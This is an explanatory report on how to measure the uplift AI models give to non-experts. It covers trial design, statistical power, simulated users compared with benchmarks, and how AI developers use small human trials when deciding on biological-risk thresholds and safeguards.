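The researchers could deal with part of this problem by adding marketing tasks, on which the marketers are the insiders and the analysts the outsiders. If both professions gained more outside their own field, the analysts' greater experience with chatbots couldn't explain it. They would still need marketing tasks of comparable difficulty and a reliable way to mark them.

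### How many people it takes

Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. With C and T as the shares of people who succeed, the number needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [C(1 − C) + T(1 − T)] / (T − C)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. In the laboratory trial, 6.6% of the control group completed all three core tasks. To detect a doubling to 13.2%, a new trial would need:

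n = 7.84 × [0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868] / 0.066² ≈ 320

That is 640 people in total, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. The number depends heavily on how many people succeed without AI:

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 9.4% | about 1,500 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | about 320 |
| 19% | 40% | about 70 |
| 30% | 60% | about 40 |

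The third row uses the success rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when they planned their trial. At those rates, a trial needs slightly fewer people than they recruited, so theirs would have been big enough if novices had succeeded as often as expected. A pilot can reveal early that the assumed rates are too high, if it includes enough people and lasts as long as the real trial.

*Principles and Guidelines* sets the significance threshold for new claims about AI at 0.5% instead of 5%, because the field is young and researchers can analyse their data in many ways. This raises the number of people needed in each group from 320 to about 540. The stricter threshold makes sense for a company about to retrain its staff based on one trial, but it is less suitable where missing a real danger would be worse than a false alarm. With 320 people in each group, the 0.5% threshold would cut the chance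 of detecting a real doubling from 80% to about 50%.

Counting completed steps instead of finished projects reduces the number of people needed, because everyone's partial progress provides information. Suppose novices complete an average of 4 steps out of 10 without AI and 5 with it, and the standard deviation is 2.5 steps. The effect is d = (5 − 4)/2.5 = 0.4 standard deviations, and the number needed in each group is:

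n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / 0.16 ≈ 100

If the trial counted completed steps instead of finished projects, it would need less than a third as many people, but it would measure partial progress. A novice who gets from step 4 to step 5 still has no finished product, and AI could help everybody with the easy early steps without helping anyone with the last one. A list of steps also assumes a particular method, so someone who reaches the goal another way would score too low. Researchers can reduce these problems by choosing steps that are useful in themselves and by also reporting the finished projects, even if there are too few for a statistical test.

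Comparing insiders' uplift with outsiders' takes many more people than measuring either. In a crossed design, each of the four scores comes from a quarter of the participants, and the estimate combines the chance errors of all four. Detecting a difference in uplift therefore takes four times as many people as detecting an uplift of the same size. With the step counts above, 200 people are enough to detect an uplift of 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting that outsiders' uplift is 0.4 larger than insiders' would take about 800, and detecting a difference of 0.2 would take over 3,000. Most of the trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed were far too small for this.

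Using each person more than once can save people, but it creates problems when participants are learning. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes several designs:

| Design | How it works | Main risk with non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | Each person works only with AI or only without it | Needs the most people |
| Crossover | Each person works with AI for one period and without it for another | What people learn from AI helps them later without it |
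| Interleaved | Chance decides for each task whether the person may use AI | Lessons from AI tasks spread to the others |
| Before and after | Everyone does a task without AI, then repeats it with AI | Practice looks like uplift |
| Stepped wedge | Every group gets AI eventually, at different times | Other changes over time look like uplift |

The parallel design is usually the safest for non-experts, because they can't unlearn what a chatbot has explained well. It is also the only one of the five designs in which one group still hasn't used the AI when everyone is tested at the end.

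The stepped wedge suits companies that already plan to introduce a tool gradually. One specialist told Paskov and colleagues that researchers make too little use of such roll-outs, which cost little because a firm often can't give everyone a new tool at once. But the order in which teams get the tool has to be random, or at least unrelated to people's skill. If the keenest teams get the chatbot first, any gains from their enthusiasm will look like uplift from the tool.

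### Controls who use AI, dropouts and new models

Control participants can easily use AI in secret. As a specialist pointed out to Paskov and colleagues, patients in a drug trial who don't receive the drug probably can't get hold of it, whereas anyone can open a chatbot. If AI gives all its users the same benefit, the measured uplift is:

measured uplift = (share of AI group using AI − share of control group using AI) × true uplift

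Suppose the true uplift is 20 points, 90% of the AI group use the chatbot and 30% of the control group secretly use one. The trial will measure an uplift of (0.9 − 0.3) × 20 = 12 points. Because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, the trial will also need 1/0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as many people as it would if everyone followed their assignment.

To keep the control group from using AI, specialists have suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking chatbots on the network and keeping the two groups apart. Another idea is an amnesty after the study, when people can admit to using AI without losing their pay. Some would then remove the people who cheated from the data. This is risky, because those people may be the ones who were struggling. Removing them from the control group alone would raise its average and make uplift look smaller.

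*Principles and Guidelines* instead recommends using the intent-to-treat effect as the main result. This effect counts everyone in their assigned group. In the example, the separate estimate for people who follow their assignment is 12/0.6 = 20 points, the true value. But this estimate assumes that the amnesty or the computer logs give accurate shares of users, and that assignment affects scores only through the use of AI.

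*STREAM*'s appendix recommends bonuses for reaching milestones, since real attackers would be highly motivated and participants might look less capable if they had no bonus to work for. But Paskov and colleagues point out that a bonus also gives the control group a reason to cheat. Bonuses are probably worth that risk in a supervised laboratory where the researchers control the computers, but a flat rate may do less harm when people work at home.

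Even without cheating, a marketer with the chatbot may show a useful formula to a colleague in the control group, which also reduces the measured uplift. Researchers can avoid this by assigning whole offices to one condition. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a trial that assigned whole courses, covering 30 undergraduate and 25 graduate classes. Courses that had AI in one term had to switch conditions in the next, which helped the researchers account for changes in how much students were already using AI.

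The disadvantage is that people in the same class or office resemble each other, so each extra person adds less information. The required number rises by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of people in each cluster and r measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With 25 people in each office and r = 0.1, the factor is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. A trial that needed 200 individuals would need 680 people in 27 or 28 offices.

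Dropout can undo random assignment. Suppose 100 marketers start in each group. In the AI group, 90 finish and 36 of them (40%) succeed, while in the control group 75 finish and 15 of them (20%) succeed. Among those who finished, uplift is 20 points. If all 10 missing AI users would have failed and all 25 missing controls would have succeeded, the success rates would be 36% with AI and 40% without it, and uplift would be −4 points. Under the opposite assumption, uplift would be 31 points. Both extremes are unlikely, but they show how much the result depends on the participants who dropped out.

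The best remedy for dropout is to pay people for attending and follow up with those who leave. Researchers can also count anyone who drops out as a failure. This is reasonable for an eight-week project, where giving up is a way of failing. It is less reasonable if people in the control group leave because they resent not having AI, since they might have succeeded at the same project at work.

A model can change during a trial. A cybersecurity specialist told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started refusing far more requests, under the same name, while the team was still designing its experiment. If some participants get the old version and others get the new one, they don't all receive the same treatment. If everyone switches at once, the comparison with the control group is still valid, but it measures the effect of a product that changed during the trial. Researchers should ask the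 developer for a fixed version and record exactly which version participants used.

New models also come out before the results are ready. Companies launched four leading models during the laboratory trial, according to METR's post. Rigorous trials take many weeks, but developers often have only days or a few weeks between training a model and preparing its release. The post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers can run on every model. If decisions required constant evidence, a trial could run continuously, with new participants trying each new model.

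A continuous trial would need to recruit new control participants throughout. Over time, people get better at using AI, and the web changes, so comparing this year's AI users with last year's controls would mix those changes with the effect of the model.

According to the post, a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run the operation, is a bigger obstacle than money. The laboratory trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. By comparison, two biology benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million. If costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, a trial with 640 people would cost about $8 million. The true figure would probably be lower, since the post describes most of the costs as fixed.

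A trial with novices doesn't show what AI could do for teams of experts, who are harder to recruit and whose original research is harder to score. Researchers also don't yet know whether trials underestimate or overestimate AI's real-world effects. The post therefore advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows a need for them.

Readers can judge a trial only if they know what happened in it. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, three were unlikely to be published because of commercial or security concerns. One specialist found it hard to tell from developers' reports whether participants had worked for a day or a week. *STREAM* suggests that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about them.

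*Principles and Guidelines* gives a template for stating results that covers the population, the task, the AI, the comparison, the effect with its interval, and the period. The company's result might read: "Among marketers at one firm with no training in statistics, four weeks' access to a named version of a chatbot raised the share of correct analyses by 20 percentage points (95% interval 12 to 28), compared with web search." Applying this result to lawyers, to harder analyses or to next year's chatbot would require more evidence.

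## Whether better benchmarks or simulated users can replace trials with people

Trials with people are a slow and expensive way to estimate uplift. The main candidates to replace them are benchmarks and simulated users (language models told to act like people asking for help).

### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks are quick, cheap and easy to repeat. A developer can compare this month's model with last year's, and other researchers can check the result without recruiting participants.

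Trials can't keep up with new models. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), an unusually fast trial of AI tutors, collected data over two months in the summer of 2026 and was published in September. It already lists newer models that it didn't test, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A benchmark can at least give some evidence about the models people are using now.

Benchmarks can also show that a model lacks knowledge its users need. If a model working alone gets 5% of drug doses right, laypeople are unlikely to learn the right dose from it. A high score is weaker evidence of how well people will do with the model, as the Oxford trial showed.

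### When an agent does the whole task

The gap between a model's score and its users' results might shrink as people delegate more. A marketer, for example, could ask an AI agent for a finished analysis instead of asking a chatbot how to write each formula. She would then have fewer chances to make mistakes. If people delegated the whole task, T would equal M, and a benchmark made up of whole tasks would measure what people achieve with AI.

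This argument from delegation is partly right. In the earlier invented example, the chance of getting through all four steps, from stating the problem to carrying out the advice, was 32% (0.6 × 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8). An agent that did the last step itself would raise this to 40% (0.6 × 0.95 × 0.7). If users also accepted whatever it produced, the chance would be 57% (0.6 × 0.95). That is still far below the model's 95%, because the agent would have incomplete instructions 40% of the time.

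Someone outside the field still has to specify the task, supply facts about their own situation and decide whether to accept the result. The marketer may ask which customers are leaving when she needs to know which ones a discount would keep. She may not think to mention that the company merged two customer databases in March. An agent can reduce these problems by asking questions, but delegating the work may make it harder for her to judge the result, because she sees the finished report and not any step that went wrong.

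Experiments with customer-service agents suggest that users still affect the result when the agent does the work. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers who wanted to change a flight or return a purchase. The customers only had to tell the agent, which was based on GPT-5.2, what they wanted, and it made all the changes. On the same tasks, the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones.

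How people express themselves may also affect the result. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study, *Lost in Simulation*, with an older agent based on GPT-4o. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for American speakers of Standard American English but 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. All these customers received written instructions about what to ask for, whereas a marketer doing an analyst's work would have to decide that herself.

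No trial seems to have tested the argument from delegation directly. The closest result is from *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), a trial in which over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions. AI raised their earnings, which depended on speed and quality, by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing, but by only $0.34 a minute on tasks that involved several steps in other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. However, the participants had a text chatbot with few tools, so the result shows little about agents that can do those steps themselves.

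### ChatBench

In *ChatBench* (2025), the Microsoft researchers Chang, Anderson and Hofman compared a model's score with its users' results on the same questions. They used 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. In the main study, 650 American adults each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, both from 2024. Participants earned 10 cents for each right answer. They could write to the chatbot however they liked, but they couldn't copy and paste the question.

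The table gives the percentage of correct answers when people went straight to the chatbot. The models working alone received the full question and could answer in their own words.

| | No AI (GPT-4o group) | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | No AI (Llama group) | Llama alone | People with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 78 | 99 | 92 | 81 | 88 | 86 |
| High school maths | 41 | 85 | 70 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
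| College maths | 28 | 73 | 52 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| Physics | 55 | 97 | 84 | 46 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral judgement | 73 | 72 | 79 | 79 | 49 | 72 |

In maths and physics, people with GPT-4o scored 7 to 21 points below GPT-4o alone. People with Llama differed clearly from Llama alone only on the moral questions, where they did much better because they could often see that the model was wrong. As a result, GPT-4o's lead over Llama shrank from 25 points when the models worked alone to 9 when people used them. In another condition, where people tried each question themselves first, the lead was 5 points.

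The benchmark did rank the two models correctly. Averaged over the five subjects in the table, uplift was about 20 points with GPT-4o and 8 with Llama. But with only two models, any test has an even chance of getting the order right by luck.

Letting the models answer freely brought benchmark scores closer to users' accuracy. Many published scores come from tests in which the model may reply only with the letter of an answer. Scores from that format differed from users' accuracy by an average of 21 points, compared with 10 points when the models could answer freely. Even these scores were a poor guide to individual questions. The correlation between the models' accuracy on a question and their users' accuracy was about 0.45, but would have been around 0.9 if the users had simply matched the models. The correlation between the models' accuracy and how much people improved on each question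 was about 0.27.

Only 34% of the conversations resembled the benchmark, meaning that the user closely restated the question and submitted the model's answer. The ban on pasting probably lowered this figure. Chang and colleagues defend the ban by arguing that people with a question of their own usually have nothing to paste.

Most of the errors began before the model answered. When users working with GPT-4o got a question wrong that it always got right alone, it had given them the right answer only 36% of the time, a wrong one 21% of the time and no clear answer 43% of the time. Users had often asked a slightly different question or left out a necessary number. In the Oxford trial, more of the errors came after the model had named a relevant condition. Researchers therefore can't convert benchmark scores into users' results by subtracting a standard amount.

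Low scores were not completely reliable either, because users sometimes reached the right answer on questions the model alone almost always got wrong. In nearly half of those cases, the model had given users the right answer, perhaps because they had asked in a more helpful way.

### Testing whether scores predict uplift

To show that a benchmark predicts uplift, researchers would need to test several models in one trial with a control group, then calculate the correlation between the models' scores and their measured uplifts. Here are four invented models:

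| | Benchmark score | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50 | 4 points |
| Model 2 | 60 | 10 points |
| Model 3 | 70 | 6 points |
| Model 4 | 80 | 12 points |

The average score is 65 and the average uplift is 8. The correlation multiplies each model's two distances from these averages, adds up the products and divides by a measure of how widely the numbers vary:

r = [(−15)(−4) + (−5)(2) + (5)(−2) + (15)(4)] / √(500 × 40) = 100 / 141 ≈ 0.71

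Four models are far too few to establish this relationship, even though it looks strong. If scores were unrelated to uplift, a correlation at least this far from zero would turn up about 29% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.79 to 0.99. A study would need about 13 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.7, and about 29 to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.5. A trial of 13 models with 100 people per model and 100 in a control group would need 1,400 people.

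Adding one very weak model can produce a high correlation between scores and uplift, because that model will probably be lowest on both. That correlation wouldn't help anyone choose between the leading models.

At least three published trials have tested 12 or more models, but none appears to report this correlation. The earliest, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), gave 300 professional translators either one of 13 models or no AI. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. The same increase saved slower translators 21.1% of their time and faster ones 4.9%, so a measure that predicts the average gain may be badly wrong for particular users.

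By contrast, in the 2025 trial, which also used 13 models, people finished tasks about 8% faster for each year of progress in the models, but the quality of their work stayed flat, even though more computing power made the models' own work better. Merali suggests that users settle for a certain quality. That can't be the whole explanation, because many people missed out on a bonus by settling. The average grade with AI was 3.9 out of 7, and the bonus started at 5. With roughly 36 people per group, the trial could also have missed a moderate improvement in quality.

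Both trials compared people's results with the models' training and release dates instead of their benchmark scores. They also tested professionals in their own fields, not outsiders.

### StudentBench

The third trial with enough models is StudentBench, which measured what people could do after they stopped using AI. Northcutt and colleagues tested 2,383 adults, mostly aged 18 to 24, on the maths or verbal part of the GRE, an exam for entry to American graduate schools. Participants answered 27 questions, reviewed their mistakes and spent an hour with an AI tutor, with an expert human tutor or watching unrelated videos. They then answered 27 new questions without help.

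| | Average gain between the two tests |
|---|---|
| Unrelated videos | 7.8 points |
| Human tutors | 14.9 points |
| AI tutors (12 tested on both parts) | 12.1 to 16.0 points |

After adjusting for starting scores, AI tutoring added about 6 percentage points to the gain from watching videos (95% interval 4.1 to 8.2), or between one and two more correct answers. This is good evidence that people can learn from current models and keep the benefit for at least a few minutes. But nobody in the trial spent the hour doing practice questions alone, so the trial can't show how much an AI tutor adds to a practice book. The students were also revising general skills for an exam, not entering another profession.

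The claim that AI tutors were as good as human ones is weaker. Human tutors were ahead by only 0.6 points on average, but the researchers counted the two as equivalent if they differed by up to 4.1 points, which is two-thirds of AI tutoring's advantage over the videos. On the verbal part alone, the result didn't meet even this standard. The study, by the company Handshake AI, also had only 140 sessions with human tutors, compared with more than 2,000 with AI.

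StudentBench tested 12 AI tutors on both parts of the exam, but it can't settle whether benchmark scores predict uplift. It detected no differences between the tutors' effects on learning (p = 0.755). The tutors' average gains had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and chance alone would produce about 1.2. By a rough calculation, even a benchmark that perfectly predicted the tutors' true effects would have a correlation of only about 0.4 with the measured ones. A clearer answer would need more students per tutor, or tutors that differed more.

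Experts who compared the AI tutors' lesson plans found clear differences and tended to prefer plans by Anthropic's Opus models. But students taught by one Opus tutor had the largest average gain (16.0 points), while those taught by another had the third smallest (12.6). Experts may be able to tell which model writes better lessons even when students don't learn noticeably more from that model.

### Simulated users checked against real ones

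Simulated users are an inexpensive way to include the person a benchmark leaves out. The simulated patients in the Oxford trial poorly predicted how real ones would do, but they had not been trained on how real people behave.

Chang and colleagues tested whether such training helps. They trained GPT-4o on real users' conversations about 237 of their questions, then had it play the user on 159 others. This table gives the correlation between each method's accuracy on a question and real users' accuracy:

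| | Users of GPT-4o | Users of Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, letter only | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Benchmark, free answer | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated users without training (two designs) | 0.41 and 0.50 | 0.39 and 0.43 |
| Simulated user trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Untrained simulated users were generally no better than the free-answer benchmark, mainly because they made too few mistakes. Training helped, but the trained simulator's correlation of 0.63 accounts for only about 40% of the variation between questions (0.63² ≈ 0.40). For Llama, the trained simulator barely beat the benchmark, which needed no human data. The simulator had also learned from conversations with both models, but to replace a trial, it would have to predict how people do with a model that no real user has tried.

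Work from 2026 has found similar problems with other simulators. *Lost in Simulation* and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* both used τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulated users with real people. Short messages made up 29% of what real people wrote but only 1% of what GPT-4o wrote when playing the customer. 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at the start, which makes the agent's job easier. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several other studies that found models playing users too predictable and cooperative.

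More capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically, and neither did four models trained specifically to imitate people. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to correct the faults they had found, some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall score for similarity to people fell from 71 to 65 out of 100.

Simulated users can also make an agent look worse than it is. Seshadri and colleagues found that tasks which always failed with a simulated customer succeeded 31% of the time with Americans, while tasks that succeeded 60% of the time in simulation did so only 39% of the time with people. Some of this is probably an artefact of sorting the tasks by their results in five simulated runs, because five failures in a row are often partly bad luck. But the agent's success rate on the full set of retail tasks also varied from 67% to 76% depending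 on the simulator, so a developer could get a better result just by changing the simulated customer.

Correcting for these errors with a small study of real people may not work. Suppose simulated users succeed 75% of the time with an old model and 85% with a new one, while real people succeed 60% of the time with the old one. A researcher who subtracts the same 15-point gap would predict 70% for real people with the new model. But simulated users supply missing facts without being asked. If the new model is better because it asks for those facts, the simulation will understate the improvement, and real people might reach 80%.

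Simulating non-experts is probably harder than simulating customers. Returning a pair of shoes takes no special knowledge, but a model playing a novice in medicine or statistics has to act as if it lacked knowledge it has. A real patient may leave out an important symptom because it doesn't seem important, and the model would have to leave it out for the same reason.

### What each substitute can stand in for

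This ranking runs from the most to the least useful substitute for a trial. It is based mostly on the correlations in ChatBench, so it may not hold for longer tasks.

| Substitute | What it can stand in for | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulated users trained on real people and checked against them | Early comparisons on tasks like those in the training data | Results for new kinds of people, tasks or models |
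| 2. Benchmarks with complete problems and free answers | A check that the model has the necessary knowledge | What users leave out, misread or reject |
| 3. New models run on old conversations | A check that a known mistake has gone | What the user would have written next |
| 4. Simulated users without such training | A search for faults that appear only in long conversations | Success rates with real people |
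| 5. Benchmarks with letter-only answers | A quick comparison of very different models | How well people do with either model |

The position of old conversations is a judgement, since nobody seems to have measured how well they predict a new trial's results.

No substitute in the table measures how well people do without AI (C), so none can measure uplift by itself. Researchers could reuse the control group from an earlier trial, but only for a while. The substitutes also can't show what people have learned.

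Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers use simulated users to compare many agents, then have real people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. A company with ten versions of an assistant could test all ten on simulated users and the best two on real people. It should also include in the second test one version that did badly in simulation, because simulated users may have ranked it low for something real people would find helpful, such as asking a lot of questions.

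## How uplift evidence is used in decisions to release AI models

Companies that build the most capable AI models use benchmarks, expert opinion and small trials with people to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to add. For the most serious kinds of misuse, they usually define their thresholds in terms of uplift, stating what a model would enable particular groups of people to do.

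A benchmark score would make a poor threshold for release, because releasing a model changes little if the dangerous facts it repeats are ones any search engine would find. The risk depends on how much uplift the model gives, which varies with who is using it. A model increases the number of people who could cause harm if it brings science graduates up to the level of specialists, and it increases the worst harm anyone could cause if it helps specialists do something nobody has done before.

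Anthropic has a threshold for each case, CB-1 and CB-2 (the letters stand for chemical and biological). A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, defines the thresholds like this:

| | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets significant help | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts |
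| What they could do | Make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Make and use new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 |

Anthropic measures both kinds of uplift against what people could do with the tools available in 2023. Comparing each year only with the one before could miss a large increase that builds up through small yearly gains.

### Claude Opus 4 and a threshold nobody could rule out

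In May 2025, CB-1's predecessor was ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which had almost the same wording. To test whether two new models reached ASL-3, Anthropic ran a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 outside contractors had up to two days to write a plan for a hypothetical attempt to acquire a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet access, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

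| | Average score | Ratio to control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 |

Anthropic's analysis had put the highest acceptable ratio at 2.8, and a ratio of 5 or more would have meant significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, and every participant made at least one mistake serious enough to count as a critical failure. But Anthropic considered 2.53 too close to 2.8 to rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold.

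The trial's small size supports that caution. The scores for Opus 4 and the control group each had a margin of ±13 points. If these margins are standard deviations, the reading that gives the narrowest interval, and each group had eight people, a 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 1.7 to 3.7. The true ratio could therefore easily have been above 2.8.

The other evidence on Opus 4 was mixed. Biosecurity specialists at Deloitte who questioned it for three days found substantially more risk in some areas, though it still made critical errors. Working alone, it scored 0.83 on one of two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 threshold Anthropic had set for evidence that the model had reached ASL-3. It beat experts on 17 of 33 knowledge questions, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern.

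Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections and Sonnet 4 with the weaker ASL-2 ones. It called the use of ASL-3 precautionary because it had not shown that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for ASL-3. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the main added protection as classifiers, programs that check messages in real time and block a narrow class of harmful content.

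Adding safeguards without proof that they are needed can be reasonable when leaving out needed safeguards would do much more harm than adding unneeded ones. If it would do 1,000 times as much harm, safeguards that work are worth adding whenever the chance that they are needed is above one in a thousand. A trial with eight people in each group can't show that the chance is anywhere near that low.

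### Trained biologists and Claude Mythos Preview

The Mythos Preview card reports two trials with PhD-level biologists who were not experts in biological weapons or defence against them. They were not novices, but most were probably working outside their specialism, like the marketers who wrote articles at IG.

In the first trial, participants had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult, previously published virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would have made the procedure fail.

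| | People or runs | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone, with extra tools | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than a control group of six who had only the internet. None of the protocols would have worked, and the best had two critical failures. Anthropic had set the threshold for a notable result at an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures.

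Mythos Preview did about as well alone as with a biologist, so the biologists' training may have added little to the written protocol. If so, a novice who submitted the model's protocol unchanged would have scored about as well as the biologists did. The comparison is weak because there were only five runs and the model had extra tools, but it suggests that written plans are a poor way to distinguish how much a model helps experts from how much it helps novices.

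In the second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours to plan a hypothetical catastrophe. The card reports no control group, so outside experts had to judge the model's contribution from the finished plans. They found no plan that was both heavily assisted and likely to succeed, and saw no clear change from earlier models. The model often elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea instead of challenging it.

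Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to test the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic counts a median of 2 as a meaningful sign of CB-1 capability, but a sign of CB-2 capability would require a 4 from at least a third of the experts.

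Several of these specialists independently concluded that the model helped most where the user knew least. One warned that this might be partly an illusion, because people have trouble recognising mistakes outside their own field.

Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had reached CB-1, but applied the CB-1 safeguards anyway. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2. It also decided against a general release, because of the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, not because of these trials.

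### What developers have reported since

A threshold that depends on "significant help" requires a lot of judgement. In the April card, Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading, many models already give expert teams significant help because they make people more productive. The company said CB-2 was meant to mark a much larger change, such as continuous access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the wording.

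The wording mattered for Mythos 5. In its June 2026 card, copied in *claude fable 5*, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2 but called the judgement "much less clear" than before, and thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, Anthropic argues that the model has not crossed CB-2 because its weaknesses limit its ability to substitute for scarce human expertise.

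Rewriting a threshold as models approach it looks suspicious, because a company can use the new wording to avoid an unwelcome decision. Anthropic had, however, announced the likely change two months before the Mythos 5 card, and the older wording was nearly useless if many existing models already met it. Outsiders could trust such revisions more if the company stated, before testing the next model, which result would cross the threshold.

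Anthropic has continued to test its models with people. Its card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) includes a virology trial, and its card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) includes one on creative biology. For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, it held 16-hour exercises, and the blogger thezvi quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in another. No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

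These figures are estimates of C, not measurements. The programmers in METR's first trial misjudged how AI affected their work, so people's guesses about what they would have done without AI deserve little weight. A control group of 16 would have been more informative than the opinions of 32 people who all had the model.

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. It listed none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. The comparison is a snapshot and leaves out a trial with GPT-4 that OpenAI published in 2024.

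*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, reviewed eight developers' evaluations of biological risk. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic reported ten evaluations for Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested for biological risk. Both reviews are older than GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, so they can't establish how OpenAI and Google test their models now.

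### Four criticisms of the evidence

The Mythos Preview protocol trial compared 12 people with 6. A trial that small can reliably detect only differences of about 1.4 standard deviations or more. When small trials do find a statistically significant effect, they tend to exaggerate its size.

A noisy result can be enough for a safety decision when a company has to rule out danger before relaxing its safeguards, as with Opus 4, because uncertainty then leads to more protection. It is not enough when the company waits for a positive sign of danger. In the planning exercise with ten biologists, one credible plan would have counted as a notable result. The absence of one was only mildly reassuring, because if 1 in 20 such people could produce a credible plan, the chance of seeing none among ten would still be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

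A high score for a written plan doesn't show that its author could carry it out, and Anthropic accepts that trials that score written plans are imperfect proxies. A low score is more informative, because someone who follows a poor plan will probably fail. But it gives only limited reassurance, since people in a laboratory can notice a failure and try again.

In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot laboratory trial with eight people, using basic, harmless procedures, and found no sign of uplift. All participants did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet, so AI had little room to help. Anthropic then co-sponsored the much larger trial by Hong and colleagues, which also found no significant uplift on the core tasks.

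Ho and Berg point out that laboratory trials can also mislead. Providing a laboratory removes an obstacle that real attackers would face, which may make uplift look larger. A trial of a few weeks may make uplift look smaller, because a determined group could keep trying for much longer.

Anthropic didn't publish Deloitte's rubric for the Opus 4 trial or explain where its limits of 2.8 and 5 came from. Ho and Berg noticed that with a control score of 25%, a ratio of 5 would require the group using AI to score 125%. Anthropic's alternative trigger was a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which would have required a score of 105% if it meant the difference between the two groups. On that reading, no model could have met this trigger or reached a ratio of 5 in that trial unless scores could exceed 100%.

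Developers have good reason to keep some details secret, since a rubric for a dangerous plan is partly a guide to making one. But stating the highest possible score and explaining what "±13%" means would reveal nothing sensitive. Ho and Berg add that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, because finding a danger brings extra costs. STREAM proposes letting outside evaluators see the sensitive details, which can reduce this problem.

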